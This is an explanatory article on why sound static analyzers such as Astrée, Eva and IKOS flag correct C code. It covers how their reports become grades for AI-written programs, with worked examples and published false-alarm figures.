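# False alarms from sound static analyzers when they grade AI-written code

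## What is a sound static analyzer, and why does it flag correct code?

A static analyzer is a program that works out facts about another program's behaviour from its source code, without running it. A sound static analyzer covers every possible execution, so if it reports that a failure is impossible, no execution can produce that failure. Engineers built such tools for software that must not crash, especially flight control software. Examples include Astrée, begun in 2001 at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris; Eva, which the French research institute CEA-List develops as part of its open-source Frama-C platform; and IKOS, which NASA publishes.

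Sound static analyzers also suit a newer job, grading C code written by AI models. A grader with thousands of generated programs needs a check that runs without a person. Proving that a program has no runtime errors, such as division by zero, requires no task-specific specification because the requirement is the same for all C programs, whereas proving that each program does its task would require a formal specification for every task. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007) makes this point about Astrée, explaining that a tool can extract the conditions to check directly from the source code. However, a sound analyzer also raises alarms on code that cannot fail, and a grader who counts alarms as defects marks that code down.

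Ordinary tests do not replace such a tool. Bühler, Cuoq and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Eva plug-in*, the manual for Eva. A function that takes two 32-bit integers and runs in a billionth of a second would take about 600 years to test on every input. They add that a test can even reach a buffer overflow and still pass, because the faulty program may happen to behave well on that run.

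### Runtime errors, sites and alarms

A runtime error is an operation that C leaves undefined or that fails when the machine executes it. Examples are division by zero, access outside the bounds of an array, use of an invalid pointer, and signed overflow, where the result of signed integer arithmetic does not fit the type. The C standard uses "undefined behaviour" for cases where it places no requirement on what the program does next. The program may stop, return a wrong number, or overwrite a neighbouring variable and carry on. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* lists a somewhat wider set of targets, which also includes machine-dependent limits, such as the size of an integer, and any assertions the user adds.

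Here, a program is safe if it has no reachable runtime error, even if it computes the wrong result. For example, a sorting function that returns immediately and leaves its input unsorted is safe.

*SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* (Black and Walia, 2020), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls a location in code where a given weakness might occur a "site". Every array access is a site for an out-of-bounds error, and every division is a site for a division by zero. An analyzer can find the sites, and the condition that each must meet, mechanically. For example, a program in *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) reads `delay[i]` from an array of ten elements, so `i` must lie between 0 and 9. It is hard to show that the condition holds in every execution, and the analyzer raises an alarm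 wherever it fails to do so. The alarm is false if no execution can fail at that site.

Miné states the relation between these notions with three sets. Let P be the set of states that the program can really reach, S the set of states that are free of error, and A the set of states that the analyzer computes. The analyzer is sound if A always contains P. It then checks whether A lies inside S:

- If A ⊆ S, then P ⊆ A ⊆ S, and the program is safe.
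- If A ⊄ S, some state in A is an error, but the program may never reach it. When P ⊆ S all the same, the alarm is false.

The remaining combination, A ⊆ S while P ⊄ S, would be a missed error, and soundness excludes it.

A perfect tool would be both sound and complete. Black and Walia define a finding as a definitive statement that a site does or does not have an error. A tool is sound if every finding is correct, and complete if it produces a finding for every site. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that produced no findings would never be wrong. So NIST also asked for findings at a minimum of 75% of the appropriate sites in at least one class of weakness.

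### Why no tool avoids false alarms on every program

No automatic tool can be both sound and free of false alarms on all programs. To see why, take any program Q that has no runtime error of its own and add a division by zero after its last line. If Q ends, the division is reached and a sound tool must raise an alarm. If Q runs forever, the division is unreachable and any alarm would be false. A tool that was right in both cases would decide for every program whether it halts, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to every nontrivial property of what programs do. Strictly, these theorems concern programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, but far too many for a tool to check one by one.

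Miné sorts the methods of program verification by what they give up. Deductive methods rely on a user to guide the proof. Model checking restricts the problem to cases that a machine can decide, and some of its tools for C examine only a finite part of the executions. Static analyzers such as Astrée and Eva accept the original source code, consider all executions and need no help from a user, but they are incomplete, meaning they can flag correct code. This trade-off suits a grader because thousands of programs are too many to prove by hand, and a pass means little if the tool can miss errors.

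The theorem does not rule out a tool that raises no false alarms on particular programs. Blanchet and colleagues started from a control program that had run for ten years without a runtime error, treated every alarm on it as false in principle, and refined the analyzer until few or no alarms remained. This approach suits cases where the programs are similar and specialists are available to refine the analyzer, but neither condition holds for a collection of AI-written solutions to unrelated tasks.

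### Intervals and a division that cannot fail

Astrée and Eva both use abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyzer runs a program once on descriptions of sets of values, instead of on one input after another. The type of description it uses is called the abstract domain. The simplest useful domain for numbers is the interval, which records only a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Adding 1 to a variable in [0, 9] gives [1, 10]. A test such as `x < 5` lowers the upper bound to 4. Where two branches meet again, the analyzer keeps the smallest interval that covers the results of both.

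Black and Walia illustrate the cost of this with a short fragment:

```c
int x = readInput();
if (x != 0) {
    x = 1776 / x;
}
```

The division is safe because the program reaches it only when `x` is not zero. After the first line, `x` can be any `int`, which is exactly the interval from the smallest `int` to the largest. The test removes zero, leaving one range that ends at −1 and another that starts at 1. The smallest single interval that covers both is the full range again, including zero. The analyzer must not leave out any value that `x` can take, so it keeps the full range. At the division, it finds zero among the possible divisors and raises an alarm.

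Whether the analyzer can exclude zero depends on where zero lies in the interval. If `x` were between 0 and 10 before the test, the analyzer could raise the lower bound to 1 and prove the division safe. A guard of `x > 0` would also work, because the values it lets through form one range.

The same thing has happened in a working tool. Mattsen (2012), in *Helping the value analysis — part 3*, ran the Frama-C plug-in that later became Eva on a program that sets `x` to `argc % 11` and returns `100 / x`. The plug-in computed the range −10 to 10 and warned of a division by zero, correctly. Mattsen then put the division behind the test `x != 0` and ran the plug-in again. The range and the warning were the same as before, although the program was now safe. (The plug-in's real domain is richer than plain intervals, as he notes, but the simpler one is enough to explain this case.)

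An imprecise range also spreads to other variables. Miné analyzes a program that exits early if `x` is zero and otherwise divides `x` by its absolute value. After the test, the interval for `x` is still [−10, 10], so the interval for the absolute value is [0, 10]. Because this interval contains zero, the analyzer raises an alarm at the division by this second variable, although the program checks only `x` for zero.

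### A loop that cannot overrun its array

The analyzer can't prove the division safe because it has no way to describe a gap in a range of values. The next program is ordinary C, and it presents two more obstacles for the analyzer.

```c
int copy_positive(const int a[100], int n, int b[100]) {
    int j = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (a[i] > 0) {
            b[j] = a[i];
            j = j + 1;
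        }
    }
    return j;
}
```

The harness, a small program that sets up the inputs and calls the function, passes it two arrays of 100 elements and an `n` of at most 100. The function copies the positive elements of `a` to the front of `b`. It cannot write past the end of `b`, because `j` advances at most once for each step of `i`, so at each copy `j` is at most `i`, and `i` is at most 99.

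The analyzer must find one description of `i` and `j` that holds every time the program reaches the loop test. It starts with the values before the loop, works through the body, combines the new values with the old ones, and repeats until nothing changes. With repetition alone, the intervals grow as follows.

| Rounds of the body | `i` at the loop test | `j` at the loop test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
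| 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| 100 | [0, 100] | [0, 100] |
| 101 | [0, 100] | [0, 101] |
| 102 | [0, 100] | [0, 102] |

The interval for `i` settles at [0, 100] because the test `i < n` keeps values above 99 out of the body. No test limits `j`, so its upper bound rises by one each time and never settles. Miné's tutorial has the same pattern in a smaller loop, which increments two variables and tests only one of them.

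Widening cuts this process short. When an upper bound has grown between two rounds, the analyzer replaces it with a far larger value, which in the basic version is infinity (for a C `int`, the largest value of the type). After the first round the upper bounds of both `i` and `j` have moved from 0 to 1, so widening sends both intervals to [0, +∞]. Another round changes nothing, and the analysis of the loop ends. The analyzer can then try to recover precision by narrowing, which recomputes the loop from the widened result and tightens any infinite bound for which the program supplies a limit. The loop test caps `i` at 99 inside the body and the increment makes that 100, so its interval shrinks to [0, 100]. There is no such limit for `j`, so its interval is still [0, +∞] at the statement `b[j] = a[i]`. The analyzer raises an alarm because `b` has only positions 0 to 99.

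The analyzer proves the read of `a[i]` safe but flags the write to `b[j]` on the same line. *Invariant Generation through Strategy Iteration in Succinctly Represented Control Flow Graphs* (2012) would attribute this loss of precision partly to widening, which it names as a major source of imprecision. It also notes that small changes to a program can prevent narrowing from recovering the lost precision.

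Widening is only part of the problem in this loop. A version of widening that tries chosen numbers before jumping to infinity could try 100 as the bound for `j`, but one more pass through the body would produce 101 and raise the bound again. The alarm would remain even if the analyzer had the tightest correct intervals at the loop test, [0, 100] for both variables. Together, the two intervals describe a rectangle, which includes points that no execution reaches, such as `i` = 3 and `j` = 100. The test `i < n` limits `i` to at most 99 but leaves the interval for `j` unchanged, so 100 is still a possible index.

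The proof needs the fact that `j` never exceeds `i`. Interval analysis can't represent this relation because it stores a separate range for each variable. Intervals can express the safety condition itself, that `j` lies in [0, 99]. According to *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains*, they can express most safety conditions, but the analysis often needs relations between variables to derive a tight bound.

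Relational domains track constraints between variables. Miné's *A New Numerical Abstract Domain Based on Difference-Bound Matrices* presents one that stores constraints of the form x − y ≤ c, such as `j − i ≤ 0`. This constraint holds before the loop, when both variables are 0. Each iteration preserves it, because copying an element raises both variables by one and skipping an element raises only `i`. Inside the body, `j ≤ i` and `i ≤ 99` give `j ≤ 99`, so the write is safe.

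Analyzers do not track every such relation all the time because doing so takes a lot of memory and time. Miné's domain needs memory in proportion to the square of the number of variables and time in proportion to the cube, so one operation on a thousand variables takes on the order of a billion steps. The programs that Blanchet and colleagues analyzed had far too many variables for a single table of relations, so they divided the variables into small groups and related variables only within a group. Options and annotations can make an analyzer precise enough to clear both the division and the loop, but someone has to choose them, and the more precise analysis usually takes longer.

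Many false alarms on safe code come from the same few losses of precision. *The Astrée Static Analysis Tool* (Cousot, 2007) describes a program that sets `X` and `Y` to 0 and 1 in one branch and to 1 and 0 in the other, then divides by `X - Y`, which is always 1 or −1. Once the branches meet, the intervals are [0, 1] for both variables and [−1, 1] for their difference, which includes 0, so a naive analysis flags the division. Cousot also shows that plain interval arithmetic puts `x - x` anywhere between −100 and 100 when `x` lies in [0, 100], because it treats the two occurrences of `x` as independent. Other false alarms come from missing facts about the program's surroundings. Blanchet and colleagues got many overflow warnings for counters that could not overflow in practice because the machine never runs long enough. In the copy loop, an analyzer without the bound of 100 on `n` would also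 flag the read of `a[i]`.

### The error in the grade runs one way

In Mattsen's two runs, the analyzer gave the same warning for the buggy program and the fixed one. Someone who saw only the analyzer's output could not have told them apart, and a grader that counted warnings would have given both the same mark. Cousot concludes that, because false alarms are hard to distinguish from real ones, the only effective goal is zero alarms, which amounts to a full proof.

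A clean result is much more informative than an alarm. Bühler and colleagues explain that Eva warns at a division unless the set of divisors it computes excludes zero. That set includes every value the divisor can take, so if Eva gives no warning, the divisor cannot be zero when the program runs. This holds under the assumptions of the analysis: the inputs the harness allows, the sizes of types on the target machine, and the behaviour of any stubs, which are models that stand in for functions whose source the tool does not analyze. If the harness only passes 10 for `n`, a clean result covers only that value.

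The claim of soundness also assumes that the tool has no bug that makes it miss errors. Black and Walia checked this for Astrée and Eva on Juliet 1.3, a collection of small synthetic C programs with deliberate bugs. They compared the list of known bugs with each tool's warnings. A single bug without a warning would have disqualified the tool, unless a reasonable difference in assumptions explained it. Both tools passed. The first comparisons almost always produced thousands of mismatches, but the tools' output exposed thousands of mistakes in NIST's list of known bugs. This is good evidence that the tools are sound, although the programs are tiny and the two evaluators planned from the start to interpret their rules liberally.

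If a grade passes a program only when the analysis completes without an alarm, the pass rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of safe programs, under the stated assumptions. Suppose 60 of 100 generated programs pass. Those 60 are safe, and any number of the other 40 may be safe too, but the analyzer's output alone is not enough to determine how many.

A grade that counts alarms is harder to interpret. Blanchet and colleagues found that one cause of imprecision often leads to many false alarms later in the code, so a single improvement to the analyzer typically removed dozens of alarms, if not hundreds. Ten alarms in an AI-written program may all come from one harmless cause.

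The alarm count can also be too low when one of the alarms is real. Cousot explains that after a possible memory error, Astrée continues with only the executions in which the error did not occur. If the copy loop really could write past the end of `b`, the stray write might set another variable to zero, and a later division by that variable might fail at a site the analyzer had cleared. The program would still fail a zero-alarm grade because of the first alarm, but the count would not include the division error.

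## What do Eva, RTE, Astrée and IKOS report, and how does a report become a grade?

Eva and Astrée list alarms, IKOS sorts its checks into classes, and RTE, like Eva a Frama-C plug-in, generates conditions for other tools to prove. None of them gives the program a score, so the grader decides how to turn a report into one, and two graders can get quite different scores from the same report.

### Eva

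Eva starts at an entry point, usually the function `main`, and carries sets of possible values forward through the program. *The Dogged Pursuit of Bug-Free C Programs*, an overview of the Frama-C platform, explains that Eva analyzes the body of a called function with the values from that particular call. Wherever Eva cannot rule out an error, it writes the condition it could not prove as an assertion in ACSL, Frama-C's language for stating properties of C code. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a loop that writes to `t[i]` for `i` from 0 to 10, where `t` has ten elements. Eva reports `assert i < 10` but not `assert 0 <= i`, because it has proved that `i` is never negative.

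If a divisor may be zero or something else, Eva raises an alarm and can then continue the analysis with zero removed from the possible values. If zero is the only possible value, Eva raises an alarm and stops following that path. It raises no alarms for code further along the path because it treats that code as unreachable. A program that is certain to fail on its first line can therefore end up with one alarm, however many errors follow.

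Bühler and colleagues describe a loop that moves a pointer forward from one variable until it equals the address of another. C does not specify how unrelated variables are laid out in memory, so Eva raises an alarm for the comparison. It then assumes that the two addresses differ and concludes that the loop never ends. Eva would therefore report no alarms in any code after the loop, even though the loop does end on most real machines.

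Some alarms are redundant. In another of their examples, a program divides by `x * y` and on the next line computes a remainder modulo `x`. Eva raises an alarm on both lines, although `x` must be nonzero if `x * y` is nonzero.

The count also depends on which operations Eva treats as errors. By default it warns about signed overflow, misaligned pointers, and floating-point results that are infinite or not a number. It does not warn about unsigned overflow, whose result C defines, or about a pointer outside its array's bounds if the program never uses it. Users can change most of these defaults with options.

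CEA-List's current release is Frama-C 33.0, from July 2026. Upgrades can change the alarm count on identical code, so scores from different versions are not strictly comparable. According to Frama-C's release notes, version 30.0 added a signed-overflow alarm that Eva had been missing on the remainder operation and removed some false overflow alarms on division. Version 32.0 added the pointer alignment check.

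### RTE and the proof plug-in WP

RTE comes with the same Frama-C release but does not analyze values. It writes an assertion at every site, whether or not the code is safe. For the statement `if (*p < 0) *p = -(*p);` it writes two assertions, that `p` is a valid pointer and that `*p` is greater than the smallest `int`. The second is needed because negating the smallest `int` gives a number one too large for the type. A count of RTE's assertions measures how much there is to prove, and a long correct program will have more than a short broken one.

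Another plug-in then has to prove or check the assertions. Eva can prove them with the value sets it computes. E-ACSL can check them while the program runs, but the result holds only for those runs. WP works on one function at a time. For each assertion, it produces a formula that must be true if the assertion always holds, and passes it to automatic solvers. According to the Frama-C website, the solvers prove up to 98% of the formulas in real-world case studies.

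WP needs more help from the user than Eva does. The user writes a contract for each function, stating what it requires of its inputs and what it guarantees in return. The user also writes a loop invariant for each loop, a property that holds before the first iteration and that every iteration preserves.

WP needs an invariant because it does not step through a loop as Eva does. It proves that the invariant holds at the start and that one arbitrary iteration preserves it. When checking the loop body, it can use only the invariant, the loop test, and whatever the loop leaves unchanged. If the user has written no invariant, WP has almost no information about the variables that the loop changes.

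Take the copy loop from the previous section, with a contract that limits `n` to 100 and gives both arrays 100 elements. The write to `b[j]` is safe, but without an invariant `j` could be any number, and the assertion stays unproved. Two lines above the loop are enough:

```c
/*@ loop invariant 0 <= j <= i;
    loop assigns i, j, b[0 .. 99]; */
```

The first line gives the relation between `i` and `j` that intervals could not express, and with it WP can prove the write safe. The second line lists what the loop may change.

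An unproved assertion under WP can have three causes: a real error, a missing annotation, or a solver that failed to prove a true formula. AI-written solutions to ordinary programming tasks come without ACSL annotations unless the prompt asks for them. A grader who runs RTE and WP on the bare code would mark down almost every program with an array access in a loop. A more sensible approach is to run Eva first, then use WP only on the assertions that Eva leaves unproved, with invariants written by a person or a language model.

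### Astrée

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure designed Astrée for synchronous control software written in C without dynamic memory allocation or recursion. Such software reads sensors, computes, and sends commands in a cycle that repeats at a fixed rate. In November 2003, Astrée proved that the 132,000-line primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no runtime errors. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC of the time.

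Astrée owes this precision partly to abstract domains for the mathematics of control software. One of the École's examples is a digital filter, in which each new output includes 1.5 times the previous output minus 0.7 times the one before. If interval analysis has bounded both earlier outputs between −M and M, it treats them as independent and bounds their contribution to the next output at 2.2 times M, so the bound more than doubles with each cycle. Successive outputs are actually related, and their contributions largely cancel. Astrée has a domain for such filters and finds that the output stays between about −1,327 and 1,327. The filter domain doesn't help Astrée analyze programs that parse text or build linked lists.

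The German company AbsInt has sold Astrée since December 2009 and has extended it to C++ and multithreaded code. Astrée distinguishes alarms, which mark possible errors, from definite runtime errors. Like Eva, it can hide later errors. For example, according to AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker release 24.10*, the analyzer now stops the current context when an expression that subtracts pointers contains definitely invalid pointer arithmetic, where earlier versions continued with an approximation. AbsInt publishes two major releases a year, according to its *Release notes*. The current release in spring 2025 was 25.04, and AbsInt's *Downloads* listed 25.10 for that October. If AbsInt has kept to this schedule, the latest release as of early October 2026 is 26.04.

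### IKOS

NASA's System-Wide Safety Project funded the work on IKOS, according to *IKOS*, Brat's slides for a NASA tutorial. Debian packages IKOS 3.5 with its README, which documents the checks and the report format.

The Clang compiler translates C source into LLVM code, a lower-level language that many compilers use internally, and IKOS analyzes the translation. By default, IKOS applies basic compiler optimizations before the analysis. It therefore counts checks in the compiled code, and the total may differ from the number of sites a reader would count in the source. The README advises against aggressive optimization, which might hide errors.

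Each check ends in one of four classes:

- *Safe* means that IKOS has proved that the statement cannot fail.
- *Error* means that the statement always fails, or that it never runs.
- *Unreachable* means that the statement never runs.
- *Warning* means that the statement fails in some executions, or that IKOS lacked information (about an external input, for instance), or that the analysis was too imprecise to prove the statement safe.

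The warning class mixes real errors with false alarms. The error class can also contain false alarms, because an analyzer can report a definite error in code that never runs. Suppose a program divides by a variable that is always zero, but only inside `if (x * x % 4 == 2)`, where `x` lies between 0 and 100. No square leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the division never runs. Interval analysis can't exclude the branch, and inside it the only possible divisor is zero, so the analyzer reports a "definite" error in a safe program. The same thing can happen when Eva drops a path. Code like this is rare, so a grader can reasonably treat the error class as much stronger evidence than a warning.

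The example program in the README fills a ten-element array, then writes to the element at index 10 and prints it. IKOS makes seven checks, classes five as safe and two as errors, and calls the program "definitely UNSAFE". It reports the bad write and the bad read as separate errors. Eva would raise only one alarm, at the write, because it drops a path when an error is certain to occur.

By default, IKOS warns about each call to a function it has no model of, since the call may have effects that the analysis ignores. These warnings don't indicate whether the program can fail, so a grader should filter them out before counting. IKOS also ignores floating-point variables by default. If a sum of two `double` values overflows to infinity, Eva raises an alarm under its default settings and IKOS does not.

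### What a clean run assumes

The grader sets most of the assumptions behind a run that reports no alarms, often without thinking about it. These assumptions affect both how many alarms a program gets and how much a pass guarantees.

IKOS's reports depend on the entry points it is given. It starts at `main` unless the user names other functions, and it analyzes each entry point as if it ran in its own process. Suppose an AI-written library has a function `init` that sets a nonzero table size and a function `lookup` that divides by it. If the grader names both as entry points, the analysis of `lookup` starts with a table size of zero, the default for a global variable in C. IKOS would then report a division by zero that can't happen when the caller runs `init` first.

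Input ranges have a similar effect. Bühler and colleagues run Eva directly on a function that adds two `double` values. Eva assumes the inputs can be any finite values, finds that the sum may be infinite, and raises an alarm. It would raise no alarm if a harness passed the function only numbers between 0 and 1,000. Both results are correct for their ranges, but it would be unfair to count the alarm as a defect if the task promised small numbers. If the range is very narrow, the proof is easy and a pass shows very little.

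Stubs encode assumptions about code that the tool doesn't analyze. The IKOS README includes a stub for `fgets`, the C function that reads a line of text. The stub returns either the text buffer or a null pointer, because the real function returns a null pointer when there is nothing left to read. If the stub left out the null case, IKOS would pass a program that uses the result without checking it. When a function has neither source nor stub, IKOS assumes that it changes no global variables and returns a properly initialized value. In such cases, Eva uses an ACSL specification of the function, or a built-in model if it has one.

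The size of a type such as `long` depends on the target machine. Multiplying two `long` values of 100,000 gives ten billion, which fits in 64 bits but overflows 32. Eva assumes a 64-bit machine by default, while IKOS takes the sizes from Clang on the computer where it runs. A grader who runs the tools on 64-bit Linux therefore won't find out whether this multiplication overflows on Windows, where `long` has 32 bits.

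The tools have some built-in assumptions. IKOS assumes a single thread and no signals or interrupts. In an expression such as `f() + g()`, C doesn't specify which function runs first, and Eva picks one order without a warning. If `f` changes a variable that `g` divides by, a run with no alarms covers only the order Eva picked.

### Coverage

Analyzers check only the code they reach from the entry point, so Eva raises no alarm at an operation it never reaches. The usual guarantee holds there only vacuously, because no execution under the stated assumptions gets to the operation.

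An AI-written program can easily get a clean report because the analysis never reached most of its code. A command-line program often begins with a test such as `if (argc != 3) return 1;`, which makes it stop unless the user has supplied two arguments. If the harness sets `argc` to 1, the analysis covers only the test and the `return`, and any buffer overflows in the rest of the program go unreported. The analysis also misses code when the harness never calls one of the functions, or when a faulty stub never returns.

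All the tools offer some way to notice unreached code. Frama-C's Metrics plug-in estimates how much of the code Eva covered and lists the statements Eva proved unreachable. Astrée reports statistics on reached code, and the IKOS summary gives the number of unreachable checks. WP analyzes each function separately, so it does not depend on reaching them, but it has a similar problem. If a contract requires something impossible, such as an `n` that is both positive and negative, WP can prove every assertion in the function.

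A grader can require a minimum coverage before accepting a clean run. The minimum should probably be below 100%, because careful programs check for situations that never arise under the harness, and the branches that handle them are rightly unreachable. A single well-chosen input can reach every line of the copy loop, so high coverage is not enough on its own and needs to be reported with the width of the input ranges.

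### Three scoring rules

Three simple rules turn a report into a score:

- The zero-alarm grade is a pass if the analysis completes and raises no alarm, and a fail otherwise.
- The proven-site share is the number of sites at which the analyzer ruled out the error, divided by the number of all sites.
- Alarm density is the number of alarms per thousand lines of code, and lower is better.

Only the proven-site share needs the number of sites. IKOS prints the total number of checks. Eva writes nothing at the sites it has proved, so a grader needs RTE to count the sites, with the same checks switched on in both plug-ins. One array access can produce two assertions, one for each end of the array, and the grader has to decide whether to count this as one site or two.

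The following program reads 100 temperatures in Fahrenheit and converts them to Celsius. It then copies those above freezing to a second array and stores the change from each reading to the next. The comments give the number of sites on each line, counting array accesses, divisions and signed arithmetic.

```c
int f[100], c[100], warm[100], step[100];
int read_sensor(void);              /* stub: -100 to 200 */

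int main(void) {
    int i, j = 0;
    for (i = 0; i < 100; i++)           /* 1 */
        f[i] = read_sensor();           /* 1 */
    for (i = 0; i < 100; i++)           /* 1 */
        c[i] = (f[i] - 32) * 5 / 9;     /* 5 */
    for (i = 0; i < 100; i++)           /* 1 */
        if (c[i] > 0) {                 /* 1 */
            warm[j] = c[i];             /* 2 */
            j = j + 1;                  /* 1 */
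        }
    for (i = 1; i < 100; i++)           /* 1 */
        step[i - 1] = c[i] - c[i - 1];  /* 6 */
    return j;
}
```

The program is safe and has 20 sites: nine array accesses, ten signed operations and one division. An analyzer that uses intervals can prove 19 of them safe. The loop tests keep `i` within bounds, and the sensor's range keeps the computed values small. The analyzer raises a false alarm at the remaining site, `warm[j]`, for the same reason as in the copy loop. It then continues with only the values of `j` from 0 to 99, so it can prove that `j + 1` does not overflow. A tool that did not narrow `j` after the alarm would raise a second one at `j + 1`.

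The program fails the zero-alarm grade. Its proven-site share is 19/20, or 95%. It has 17 non-blank lines, so its alarm density is 1,000/17, or about 59 alarms per thousand lines. The density depends on layout. Putting braces around the body of each `for` loop would bring the program to 21 lines and lower the density to about 48 without changing what the program does.

Suppose the model had written 0 instead of 9 in the conversion, so that the program divides by zero in every run. An analyzer that checks the right-hand side first proves five sites, raises an alarm at the division, and drops the path without reaching the other 14 sites. The score depends heavily on whether those 14 count as proven, since that would raise the number of proven sites from 5 to 19.

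| Scoring rule | Safe program | Program that divides by zero |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-alarm grade | fail | fail |
| Proven-site share, unreached sites count as proven | 95% | 95% |
| Proven-site share, reached sites only | 95% | 83% |
| Proven-site share, unreached sites count as unproven | 95% | 25% |
| Alarms per thousand lines | 59 | 59 |

Two of the three rules can't distinguish a safe program from one that fails every time, and the third can only if the grader handles unreached sites carefully. A single test run would usually tell the two programs apart. Counting unreached sites as unproven works well here, but it also penalizes a correct program for defensive code that never runs. Publishing the share of sites reached next to the score avoids having to choose how to count the unreached ones.

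Only the zero-alarm grade comes with a guarantee, but a single false alarm loses it, and longer programs have more places for one to occur. The proven-site share gives credit for partial proofs, but a program with 99% of its sites proven may still have a fatal error in the remaining 1%. Trivial sites, such as the division by 9 above, also raise the share, and some graders would leave them out of the count. Alarm density needs no site count and is easy to compute for any tool, but it has the weakest connection to safety of the three.

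The grader also needs a rule for analyses that run out of time or memory. Under the zero-alarm grade, these programs fail. The other two rules give no number for an unfinished analysis. Dropping these programs from the average will probably make the result look too good, because long and complicated programs are the most likely to time out.

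## How often do these analyzers flag correct code?

Published false-alarm counts can differ by a factor of a hundred for the same program. In 2003, the makers of Astrée reported that an early version of their analyzer raised 1,200 false alarms on a flight control program and a refined version raised 11. The count depends heavily on how much work specialists have done on the tool beforehand. Researchers also use different denominators to calculate false-alarm rates, so two similar rates may not be comparable.

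### Sites, lines and programs

Interval analysis raises one false alarm on the temperature program in the previous section, which has 20 sites and 17 lines. A developer could publish the false-alarm rate as 5% of sites, 6% of lines or 100% of programs. Only the share of programs measures how many safe programs fail a zero-alarm grade.

Researchers often report precision, the share of alarms that are real. In *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analyzers for security, 43 papers report precision and only 9 report a false positive rate, the share of safe cases that the tool flags. A grader needs the false positive rate, because precision also depends on how many bugs the test code contains. Suppose a tool flags every buggy site and 5% of safe sites. On code with 100 buggy and 100 safe sites, 100 of its 105 alarms are real, so its precision is 95%. On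 code with one buggy site and 1,000 safe ones, only one of its 51 alarms is real, so its precision is 2%.

Both measures require knowing which alarms are false. *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers* (2024) points out that precision can be measured absolutely on test programs that people have labelled safe or buggy, provided the labels are correct. Real software seldom has such labels, so developers often fall back on selectivity, the percentage of lines without an alarm. Selectivity penalizes a tool for reporting a real bug just as it does for a false alarm.

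### Astrée on flight control software

Blanchet and colleagues needed no labels, because their flight control program had run for ten years without a runtime error. It had 132,000 lines of C, or 75,000 after preprocessing and simplification. Before refinement, the analyzer raised 1,200 false alarms, which is 9 per thousand lines by the larger count and 16 by the smaller. After refinement, it raised 11, and only 3 on some versions of the program. The paper implies that the program had more than 100,000 operations that could in principle fail, so the share of those operations with a false alarm fell from about 1% to about 0.01%.

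The 1,200 false alarms came from an analyzer that the same group had described a year earlier. In *Design and Implementation of a Special-Purpose Static Program Analyzer*, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues reported that it raised no false alarms on about 10,000 lines of control software. The program that set off the 1,200 was larger but of the same general kind.

The earlier paper describes a method that can bound `j` in the copy loop from the first section with less computation than a fully relational domain. The analyzer stored three intervals for each variable: the range of the variable itself, of the variable plus the loop counter, and of the variable minus the loop counter. In the copy loop, `j - i` starts at 0 and never increases, so its upper bound is 0. Inside the body, `i` is at most 99, so `j` is also at most 99 and the write to `b[j]` is safe.

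Some later refinements dealt with patterns in the flight control code that came from the tool that generated it. The generated code often stored the result of a test in a true-or-false variable, did something else, and used the variable later, where a person would write one combined test. The analyzer had to keep track of what the variable implied about the numbers. Blanchet and colleagues added a domain for this, and its first version removed dozens of false alarms. According to *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012), Astrée's developers could eventually remove all false alarms on a family of Airbus control programs of up to a million lines. Souyris and Delmas explain in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that Airbus requires the few alarms left after a first run to be reduced to zero.

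This effort made sense because even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work on a large program. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that a 5% rate on a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years of manual proof. They do not show the calculation, but a 300,000-line program with as many operations per line as theirs would have about 230,000 sites, and 5% of those is more than 11,000 alarms. At half an hour each, one person would need about three years.

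The 2002 paper estimates that general-purpose analyzers typically settle 80% to 95% of potential alarms, leaving 5% to 20% open. This estimate is rough and more than twenty years old, and the open cases include real errors. Even so, it suggests that 0.01% is far from the normal performance of a tool that nobody has adapted to the code.

### AstréeA on concurrent avionics software

AstréeA extends Astrée to multithreaded programs with shared memory. It targets avionics programs, each with about a dozen threads and more than 1.5 million lines of C. Miné reports in *AstréeA* that the first prototype raised a few tens of thousands of alarms and that further specialization reduced this to around a thousand. He describes the tool as work in progress.

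The prototype was imprecise because, for each variable and thread, it kept a single interval covering all the values the thread might store there. It assumed that another thread could read any of these values at any time. For example, if a thread briefly stores 0 in a divisor while holding a lock, such an analysis can flag a division in another thread, even though that division never runs while the first thread holds the lock.

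Alarm rates differ greatly between generated and hand-written code. On one cockpit program of 2.1 million lines, AstréeA raised 1,095 alarms, and 99.94% of lines had none. About 2 million of the program's lines came from a code generator, and 0.02% of those had an alarm. Among the 100,000 lines that people had written, 0.8% did, a rate forty times as high. The developers had inserted 2,302 directives to make the analysis more precise at particular places, all but about 120 of them in the hand-written part. On a similar program for another aircraft, where less work had gone into specializing the analysis, about 3% of the hand-written lines had an alarm.

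Software that handles a lot of text is harder still to analyze. Airbus tried AstréeA on 32,000 lines of a maintenance application with intensive string processing and large arrays of structures. The first runs gave about 1,300 alarms and did not cover all the reachable code. After the engineers refined the models of the missing parts and added 197 directives, the analysis covered all the reachable code and 865 alarms remained. Most of these were unrelated to threads and came from causes such as string processing and pointer arithmetic.

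Nobody has established that all of these alarms are false, so the AstréeA figures are upper bounds on the number of false alarms. The flight control program's ten-year record was strong evidence that its alarms were false, but there is no comparable evidence for the code AstréeA analyzed.

### IKOS on a small satellite

Maxime Arthaud's slides, *IKOS: Sound Static Program Analysis*, give results for BioSentinel, a small satellite that NASA built for space biology. NASA ran IKOS on 13 applications from the satellite's flight software, after writing about 1,200 lines of code to model the framework the applications run on. IKOS made 13,680 checks and ended with 172 warnings and no definite errors.

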